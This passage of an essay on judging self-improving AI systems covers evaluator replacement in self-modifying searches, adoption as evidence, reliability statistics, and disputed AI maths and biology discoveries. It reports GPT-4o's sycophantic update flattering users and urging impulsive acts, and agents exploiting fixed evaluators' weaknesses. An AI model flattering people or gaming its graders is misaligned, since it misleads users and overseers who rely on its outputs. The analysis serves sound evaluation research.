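Chen and colleagues searched the preprint archive arXiv for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in their title or abstract. They found 173 papers from before 18 October 2026. Of these, 114 described a working loop and reported an experiment with it, and 90 called their own systems recursively self-improving. These are the results for the 90:

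| Claim | Studies considered | Studies with the relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| The last version is better | All 90 | 54 (60%) used held-out tasks |
| Gains accumulate | The 45 that claim this | 27 (60%) tested several rounds or checkpoints |
| The process repeats | All 90 | 20 (22%) tested the results of two or more complete runs |
| The method has improved | The 26 that claim this | 4 (15%) ran a swap test at equal cost |

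The researchers did not count tests of whether improvements compound.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method, 23 reported some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of those. Seven compared a changing method with a fixed one, three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets were equal, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or competing with a different system. The remaining four ran the decisive test. The later method won in three of them, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. This is some evidence that methods can improve, but four studies are too few to show how often they do.

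The 60 per cent figure for held-out tasks is probably too high. In the re-graded sample described earlier, 45 per cent of the 22 self-described recursive studies used held-out tasks and 14 per cent tested repeated runs, so the gap between the two remains after human checking. The count of swap tests is more reliable because a human coder checked all of those comparisons.

The census missed similar work that used different words, though 20 well-known studies, most from outside the search, showed much the same pattern. It also counted a test as absent if the paper did not report it, even if the researchers had run it. And it can show only that the papers on the other systems lacked the evidence of improvement, not that the systems failed to improve.

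Researchers have a reasonable excuse for not repeating their runs, since each one may involve training models or running thousands of agents. They have less excuse for running so few swap tests, because most of these studies already included some kind of comparison, and researchers could have designed it to test whether successive versions were improving.

### Rating a version by its descendants

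A system that searches for improvements must also select which version to build on, and the highest-scoring version may not be the best choice.

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was beneficial. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them modify their own code, and scores each new agent on a programming benchmark. Since modifying an agent is itself a programming task, the paper treats a better score as a sign that the agent is also better at improving itself.

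*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's own score is an unreliable sign of its potential for further improvement. It therefore rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The rating is the clade's total successes divided by its total attempts.

Suppose the company has two variants of Mender 3, each with two descendants, and tests every version on 100 tasks:

| | Own successes | Descendants' successes | Clade rating |
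|---|---|---|---|
| Variant X | 65 | 50 and 50 | 165 of 300, or 55% |
| Variant Y | 55 | 70 and 75 | 200 of 300, or 67% |

A search based only on each variant's own score would build on X, while the Huxley-Gödel search would be more likely to build on Y. The Huxley-Gödel search includes some randomness in its selection so that variants with few descendants can still be chosen.

The clade rating is useful for guiding a search, but it doesn't replace a swap test. Y may be better at changing code, or its own code may be easier to improve. The difference doesn't matter for the search, but anyone claiming that the method has improved needs to know which is true. Any fault in the benchmark also affects the rating, since the rating consists entirely of benchmark results.

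### Replacing the evaluator during the search

All the searches described so far keep their evaluators fixed. A fixed evaluator makes scores comparable, but a system may learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, or reach the highest possible score and stop improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve alongside the agents they grade. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

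When the evaluator changes, scores can rise just because the new one is more generous. The Red Queen search has four safeguards against this.

One approach divides the search into **frozen periods**. Within each period, the same evaluator grades every agent, so their scores are comparable. The search can change its evaluator only at checkpoints, and the interval between checkpoints doubles each time.

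New evaluators have to perform well on a fixed reference. The reference is a set of papers with real accept or reject decisions for reviewers of scientific papers, and a set of proofs that people have marked for graders of mathematical proofs.

**Cautious replacement** makes it harder for an evaluator to win by luck. The search compares evaluators by a low estimate of their accuracy, the fifth percentile of the values that fit their results. An evaluator that gets 9 of 10 cases right has a low estimate of about 64 per cent, while one that gets 80 of 100 right has about 73 per cent, so the second wins despite its lower success rate. The current evaluator stays if there is a tie. A replacement can still be worse than the old evaluator, by up to six percentage points if each estimate is within three points of the true accuracy.

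After the evaluator is replaced, the search deletes every score that depended on the old one and keeps the others, such as results from software tests. It also keeps the agents' work, so the new evaluator can grade an old paper or program if the search returns to it. In a control run that kept all the scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, because the old evaluator's scores still dominated it.

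Another control run shows why replacing the reviewer may be worthwhile. When the same reviewer of scientific papers was kept throughout, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's papers, so the search could no longer use its decisions to compare how well different versions wrote.

Iacob and colleagues compared their search with a Huxley-Gödel search whose evaluators stayed fixed:

| Kind of work | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen search |
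|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | Held-out tasks passed, of 28 | 21 (75.0%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Programming (Polyglot) | Held-out tasks passed, of 166 | 116 (69.9%) | 119 (71.7%) |
| Writing papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% at similar cost, 40.5% later in the search |
| Writing proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 for the best prover |

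The programming gains are small. A difference of two tasks in 28, or three in 166, could easily be luck, although the Polyglot search used fewer tokens. The DeepSWE gain also probably didn't come from better judgement by the evaluators, because the search created its best programming agent while its code reviewers were still accepting nearly everything, including most of the patches that failed the tests. Only the last reviewer rejected most failing patches, and it rejected most of the correct ones too. The gain may instead have come about because the agent and its reviewer shared much of their code, so a change that helped one could help the other.

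The gain in paper writing is larger and doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. Without that reviewer, average acceptance still rises from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent. But no human judged the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 86 per cent. The result shows that the writer became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better science.

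The proof-writing results are weaker. After a similar amount of search, a Red Queen prover scored 3.73, the same as the prover from the fixed-evaluator search. The best Red Queen prover, found later, beat a human-designed prover by 4.33 to 4.07, but this lead disappeared without the system's own grader, as noted earlier. It also earned full marks less often, on 48.3 per cent of gradings against 55.0 per cent, and its higher average came from nearly complete proofs. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is convincing.

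Most of these results address one of the five claims, that the final agent is better. For programming, papers and proofs, the main comparison is between one search of each kind, so it can't show that the process is repeatable. Iacob and colleagues ran five searches of each kind in another experiment, where agents designed training rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. All five Red Queen searches produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five ordinary searches. This is better evidence of repeatability, but the search in this experiment changed the training tasks, not the evaluator.

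Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed reference limits how good the evaluators can become. The evaluators can drift if the reference is weak or biased, and even a good reference only holds them to its own standards. For example, if a conference wrongly rejected an excellent paper, a reviewer that recognises the paper's quality is marked down.

They tried to get past this limit by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, whereas the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had favoured AI-written ones. But its accuracy on the reference was 80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for that more lenient reviewer. The reward is also justified only if the accepted AI-written papers deserved rejection. If some were good, the search was training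 its reviewers to reject good papers, and people would have to read the papers to find out.

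## What adoption shows about a system

In those studies, the evidence of improvement came from tests and graders. Mender also has customers. Suppose 1,000 firms have bought it. That number is weak evidence of improvement until people know what the firms did with Mender and how they came to choose it. So many firms could still be wrong, even if the company argues that this is unlikely.

### Four things called adoption

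People may say that a firm has "adopted" Mender when it has done any of these things:

| Kind of adoption | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the system | A firm signs up for a free month | The firm thought Mender might be useful |
| Continuing to use it | The firm renews after a year | It thinks the benefits exceed the costs, for the work it gives Mender |
| Building on its output | Programmers write new code on top of Mender's repairs | The repairs passed the firm's own checks |
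| Staking money or safety on it | A bank puts repairs into its payment software unchecked | The bank believes that serious failures are rare |

Firms may renew Mender even if most of its repairs fail. Suppose each attempted repair costs a firm $10 in fees and $40 of a programmer's time to check, and a working repair saves it $200. Mender then pays for itself if more than one in four attempts succeeds (50/200). If a thousand firms renew on those terms, that suggests they believe its success rate is above 25 per cent. It doesn't show whether Mender is reliable enough for a bank that can tolerate only one bad repair in 1,000.

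A bank has a strong reason to investigate Mender before relying on it for payment software. But the bank's decision to adopt Mender is only as informative as its investigation, and some buyers hardly investigate at all.

### Why users can be good evaluators

The best argument for counting adoption as evidence is that users meet situations no test designer thought of. Mender's company tested it on 200 faults, while customers have given it two million. A developer can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but not on a fault that a customer will introduce next month. People also put systems to unplanned uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

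Customers also have better incentives than many professional evaluators. In Gujarat, industrial plants paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors had little to lose by being lenient. By contrast, a firm that buys Mender pays the developer and loses money when a repair fails.

Epoch AI's correction of its FrontierMath benchmark is a good example of outsiders using an AI-made result that worked. Epoch had good reason to hope that the AI-assisted review was wrong, but it corrected or removed many of the math problems after people had checked the flagged errors. That human check is much better evidence that the flagged errors were real than Epoch's decision to act, but it doesn't show how many errors the review missed.

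### Why the thousandth customer may add nothing

Customers' choices are weaker evidence about a system when customers copy one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can all make the same mistake.

In their example, applied to Mender, firms decide one after another whether to buy. At the start, Mender is as likely to be worth its price as not. Each firm runs its own short trial, which gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. It can see what earlier firms decided, but not how their trials went. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

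1. Elm decides first. Its trial goes well, so it buys.
2. Hazel can infer that Elm's trial went well. If Hazel's trial also goes well, it buys. If Hazel's goes badly, the two trials cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Hazel buys. Rowan now knows that Elm's trial went well and that Hazel's probably did. Even if Rowan's own trial goes badly, the chance that Mender is worth its price is (1 + 0.7)/3, or about 57 per cent. So Rowan buys.
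4. Rowan would have bought whatever its trial had found, so its purchase tells the next firm nothing new. That firm is in the same position as Rowan and also buys, as does every firm after it.

This is an information cascade. After Elm and Hazel have bought Mender, an observer should put the chance that it is worth its price at about 75 per cent, and that figure is the same after a thousand purchases. Three published trials, all favourable, would raise it to 93 per cent (0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³)), so they would be better evidence than the thousand purchases.

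Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the chance that everybody ends up making the wrong choice. If each trial is right with probability p, it is:

**(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(p² − p + 1)]**

With p at 0.7, this is about 25 per cent, so if Mender is not worth its price, there is still a one in four chance that firms will settle on buying it. A cascade will also start quickly, since the chance that none has begun after ten firms is only 0.04 per cent. A prestigious first customer makes matters worse. If the other firms know that Elm runs better trials than they do, they will all follow Elm, and the cascade will rest on a single trial.

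Cascades are also easy to break. If someone published one unfavourable trial, as accurate as the firms' own, the observer's confidence would fall from 75 per cent to 57. A firm whose own trial had gone badly would then refuse to buy, so purchases would become informative again.

The buyers in the example decide once and never learn how anyone else got on, but a real firm can use Mender for a year, publish its results and cancel. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that people eventually settle on the right answer when they can see one another's evidence as well as their choices. But people copy one another even when the stakes are very high. The review cites research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

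### Failures that users don't see

Users can also be wrong without copying anybody. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, and the company's own tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

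OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, it knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours. None of the company's pre-release tests had specifically measured this behaviour, known as sycophancy.

The users in the trial may have reported their reactions accurately. An answer that agrees with you is pleasant to read, and you may never connect a later bad decision with the chatbot that encouraged it. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

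The trial was also less independent of the training than it looked, because OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials use the same ratings as one measure of success. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training will produce more flattery, which will then raise the update's score in the trial. This is the coupled audit described earlier, with users as both judge and auditor.

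But the episode also supports using wide release as a test. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within three days, the full release had exposed a fault that the small trial had missed. Users were subjected to the fault before it was found, which makes this a poor way to find a more dangerous one.

### Users who can't leave or never chose

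A firm may keep using a system it dislikes because replacing it would be too disruptive. If replacing Mender would disrupt a firm's work for six months, its renewal shows only that it would rather keep Mender than go through that disruption. A product can also win because other people already use it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch mention the Beta video system as a better technology that lost this way.

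Some users didn't choose the system they use. If a bank orders 5,000 programmers to use Mender, the number of users rises by 5,000, but only the bank has made a decision. Outside pressure can influence that decision too. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) observes that clients push companies to use generative AI because they believe it will cut costs.

Ho and colleagues also describe a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. If it had signed the original licence, the developer could have named a famous customer that wasn't allowed to check whether the product worked. At a leading law firm, lawyers piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive.

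### What failure-free use can prove

Use supports a more exact claim when somebody counts both the uses and the failures. Suppose the failure that matters is deleting a customer's records, and Mender 5 has made n repairs without doing so. If the true rate of deletions were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so **p ≈ 3/n**

If a system completes n repairs without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 repairs without a deletion support a claim of fewer than one deletion in 1,000. With one deletion, the same claim would need about 4,700 repairs.

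A limit of one failure in every 1,000 times a system is called on is realistic for some safety systems. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives it as the requirement for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. It would be a poor standard for Mender at a bank where it makes 10,000 repairs a year, because the bank could expect up to ten deletions a year. Supporting a claim of one deletion in a million repairs would take three million repairs without a deletion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, as even the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges.

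The 3/n rule also needs three assumptions, and each can fail badly:

- **The uses are independent.** Suppose the 3,000 repairs come from 30 firms, and each firm's programs are so alike that its repairs all succeed or all fail together. There are then only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and they support a limit of about one in ten. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic.
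- **Somebody notices every failure.** If customers notice only one deletion in ten, 3,000 repairs without a complaint support a limit of one in 100.
- **Past uses resemble future ones.** A clean record on online shops is weak evidence about payment software.

An assessor may have other evidence, such as an inspection of the code. Bayesian methods can combine it with the record of use, but the result depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore consider a range of prior beliefs and calculate the lowest chance of future failure-free operation that any of those beliefs would give.

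### What a new version does to the record

Engineers call a product "proven in use" when they rely on its past service, with or without new tests. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out what such an argument needs. The old and new environments must be similar, and so must the products. Users must be able to observe failures, and somebody must record every failure and all the time in use. A product with a bug fix usually counts as a different product.

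Their first example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate very roughly that the machines had given 50,000 treatments safely before the first incident. Even counting each treatment as an hour of operation, which is generous, the total is only a sixth of the 300,000 hours that IEC 61508 requires for its lowest safety level.

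One of the machine's faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so their early inexperience helped hide the fault. AI users change in a similar way when they come to trust a system and give it harder work with less supervision.

The other example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. It reused navigation software from Ariane 4, and engineers tested the software less because of its good record. But Ariane 5 had much greater horizontal acceleration, which pushed a number outside the range the software could handle, and the main and backup computers both crashed. The record was also limited evidence of reliability, since even all 116 launches of Ariane 4, some of them after the accident, would support only a failure rate below about one in 39.

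On the strict view, Mender 4's 3,000 clean repairs don't count toward Mender 5's total. Many AI users wouldn't know when to start a new count. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name, and didn't actively announce the one it had to withdraw. Someone who had used "GPT-4o" happily for a year had a record with several different systems.

Evaluating a new version from scratch wastes evidence if there is good reason to think it is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use deliberately cautious assumptions to learn about a new system from its predecessor's failures. As a simple illustration, suppose an evaluator is 95 per cent sure that Mender 4 deletes records less than once in 1,000 repairs, and 90 per cent sure that Mender 5 is no worse in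 this respect. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15 per cent, so the evaluator can be at least 85 per cent sure that Mender 5 also meets the limit.

The hard part is justifying the 90 per cent. Mender 5's higher average score isn't enough, because a new version can repair more faults and still delete records that the old one would have left alone.

### Heavy use and smaller gains

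Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to build on Claude's work. But the company is counting its own use of its own product, and the share doesn't show how good the code is or how much more the company produces.

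AI can write a large share of code while raising output only slightly. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6 per cent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find a much larger effect on coding activity, but most of it disappears before the software reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone) with similar developers a year earlier. With all three tools, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but only 30 per cent more releases.

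Comparing the 180 per cent rise in commits with the 30 per cent rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the agents that work alone can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than releases. New users' initial enthusiasm doesn't explain the rise in commits either. Developers who took up two ordinary coding tools also became more active, but the lasting increase was at most 23 per cent.

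Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps, previously between 30,000 and 50,000 a month, rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the stores studied. On the iPhone store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

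The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. It does show that programmers can adopt a tool without their customers adopting what they build with it. Programmers kept using the tools and built a great deal with them, but the public didn't use more new apps as a result.

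A McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), suggests a similar gap. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Across companies of all sizes, the share who said AI had added anything to operating profit stayed at about 37 per cent. The agent and profit figures cover different groups, but the share scaling up AI also rose among all companies using it, from 38 to 44 per cent. Profits may take longer than a year to appear.

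Individual users were much more positive, and 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive. People can be wrong about this. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19 per cent less productive, though other studies of such agents found gains.

In the same McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. The decision puts money at stake, but a firm makes it before knowing how well its own software will work.

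### When adoption should count

Adoption is good evidence about a system to the extent that these conditions hold:

- Users decided separately, after trials of their own. If only 12 of Mender's 1,000 customers ran a trial, the evidence is closer to 12 trials than to 1,000.
- They could recognise a failure, or somebody checked a random sample of the system's work for failures they had missed.
- They could leave without much cost, and the count includes those who did. A thousand current customers are impressive if 1,100 firms have tried Mender, and much less so if 5,000 have.
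- They bore the cost when the system failed.
- They used the version in question for the kind of work the claim covers.
- Somebody measured what they gained, as well as how much they used it.

Mender's company could provide most of this without revealing any secrets. For Mender 5 alone, it could publish how many firms tried it, how many tested it before buying and how many left within the year. It could also let an outsider draw 3,000 repairs at random from each kind of software and look for deleted records.

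## How a line of systems should gain, pass on and lose status

Suppose an outsider checks 3,000 of Mender 5's repairs and finds no deleted records. A bank still has to decide whether Mender may repair its payment software without anyone checking the repairs. That permission is a status, and the clean record may be far too little evidence for it, even if it is ample for other statuses.

### What a wrong decision would cost

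The evidence a status needs depends mainly on the harm done if somebody grants it wrongly. Let q be the probability that the system doesn't deserve the status, L the loss from granting it wrongly, and G the loss from wrongly withholding it. Granting it is worthwhile if q × L is less than (1 − q) × G, which gives:

**q < G / (G + L)**

If the company replaces Mender 4 with Mender 5 by mistake, it can restore Mender 4 within a day. Suppose this mistake would cost $50,000, and wrongly keeping Mender 4 would cost the same. The company should then promote Mender 5 if it is more likely than not to be better. Suppose the bank would save $200,000 by leaving repairs unchecked, but would lose $20 million if Mender turned out to be unfit for the work. The bank should then go ahead only if the chance that Mender is unfit is below about 1 per cent.

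Decisions that can be reversed need less evidence, which is a good argument for releasing a system to a few customers first. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies, so it needs more evidence than one that sells access.

The formula also helps show who should decide. Mender's company earns money from an early release, while the bank's customers would suffer much of the loss from a bad one. If the company decides alone, it will probably accept less evidence than the customers would want.

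Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every scientific claim from an AI system should come with a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. The same pairing works for statuses:

| Status | Evidence it needs | What that evidence doesn't show | Who should grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than its predecessor | A higher score on held-out tasks under equal conditions, from a grader that didn't choose the changes | That the system has become better at improving itself | The developer for its own use, or an outside evaluator for a public claim |
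| Able to work unaided | Unaided runs on tasks that somebody else chose, with every failure counted | That it can do the whole job of a person who does such tasks | An outside evaluator |
| Credited with a discovery | A correct result, a search of earlier work and a record of who contributed what | That it can make discoveries regularly | Specialists in the field |
| Safe to release | Direct tests for each intolerable failure, including attempts by skilled people to cause it | That it is safe for every use | A public authority if outsiders could suffer serious harm, otherwise the buyer |

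Li says a company whose evidence falls short can collect more, make a weaker claim, limit the claim to narrower conditions or present it as a possibility. For example, Mender's company could drop "safe for payment software" and say instead that Mender 5 deleted no records in 3,000 repairs to online shops.

### Statuses that developers give themselves

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a status of this kind. The company defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. In the longest range of tasks it reported, more than half of the successes involved human intervention, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts "still preliminary". The announcement is a reasonable progress report, but outsiders have little reason to treat the title as established until somebody else sets the tasks and grades the work.

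The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a direct comparison of company and official grading. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, and published the answers so that others could check them.

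The official marks are better evidence because Google DeepMind didn't choose the markers. But OpenAI's choice of markers matters much less because it published the proofs, so a mathematician who distrusted the markers could read them. Neither set of marks shows that the model worked unaided. The olympiad's president said the organisation couldn't verify how much computing the AI companies had used or whether people had helped. Someone would have had to watch the runs to justify the status "able to work unaided".

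Informal grading is fine for a developer's internal decisions. In an interview with Scientific American, OpenAI's olympiad team said that one member graded the model's answers on an internal test set, and that the model's progress made a gold medal seem possible. A mistake at that stage would have wasted some of the team's time and computing.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answered one problem, the published results would cover about 9 per cent of the problems attempted.

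Failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is correct, but they are needed to judge what the model can do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

The manuscripts also had very different levels of support. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company released versions of "many" proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks each step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) puts the share of main results with such a version at roughly 42 per cent. OpenAI was open about this, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, quotes its warning that some of the others "could have issues".

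Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Even by OpenAI's account, the audit came too late to keep these errors out of the release.

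Readers can also misunderstand what a formal check covers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) made a first classification of 38 families and recorded a formal version of the main result for 19. For another five, it recorded formal versions of only companion results or supporting lemmas. These five families have Lean files, but the files don't establish their main results.

The formal statement may also be wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed their work. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. If someone had proved one of those 11 before it was fixed, Lean would have certified a different theorem from the one in the journal.

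Finally, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, which starts with a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, the model produced a correct proof, which Lean accepted.

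They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the written paper controls a solution using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. A mathematician who used the written lemma would rely on a bound that Lean hadn't checked.

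Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. "Solved the Navier–Stokes problem" may therefore be a fair status for the Lean proof, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

AI peer review can help, but the choice of reviewer matters. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checking tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, which experts confirmed, though the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in another group's manuscript after twelve rounds of checks with Claude and OpenAI models had found none. These cases show that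 repeated checks can miss the same mistake, but they don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms.

OpenAI has since handled one result more cautiously, although it still announced the result first. On 26 October, it said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't check the claim yet. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

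Outside readers can also find that a result deserves more credit than its developer claimed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing a New Scientist report of 4 December, describes researchers who noticed that one OpenAI proof solves a harder problem about the limits of computation than the one the model was attempting.

### Who found the enzyme system?

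Credit for a discovery requires more than a correct result. The August 2026 results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* all came with Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

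The dispute about Claude's biology is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. One agent noticed short, repeated sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said its researchers had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory work.

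Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre suspects that Anthropic may have trained later models on those findings.

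The announcement involved several claims, and they need separate answers:

- **The pattern exists.** Mestre's objection supports this, because he says he found it too.
- **Claude found it first.** Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication about the system, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that it acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme itself. If Mestre's account is right, Anthropic was the first to announce the pattern but not the first to find it.
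- **Claude found it without his work.** Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. NDTV reports no established evidence to the contrary.
- **The system can edit genes.** Nobody has shown this. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the researchers don't yet know what the sequences do.

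An outside evaluator could test whether Claude depended on Mestre's work by searching the training data for it, or by rerunning the search for the pattern several times with a model trained before his team shared anything. If that model also found the pattern, it couldn't have learned it from the team's conversations. If it didn't, the older model might just be less capable. Publishing the full instructions and the agents' logs would show how much direction the scientists gave.

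### Passing a status to the next version

Nobody can afford to repeat every test for every small change, so developers often argue that a new version inherits a status. For Mender, the argument is:

1. Mender 4 had the property.
2. The change from Mender 4 to Mender 5 doesn't affect that property.
3. People use Mender 5 in the same conditions.
4. So Mender 5 has the property.

The logic is sound, but it is easy to assume, without checking, that Mender 4 had the property. If the bank tested only Mender 3, Mender 4's status rests on an earlier inheritance argument. An evaluator may also have approved the old version because of a lucky score or a faulty test.

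Showing that the change is harmless is often the hardest part. Engineers can read every altered line of an ordinary program, but retraining a model changes a huge number of weights, and nobody can tell what those changes do by reading them. Gong and colleagues warn that further training can make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests or protecting private data.

The argument is much stronger if the property depends on something the developer did not change. Suppose Mender has never been able to delete records because the bank's database rejects that command. The company can then retrain the model without affecting this protection, provided nobody changes the database permissions or gives Mender a way around them.

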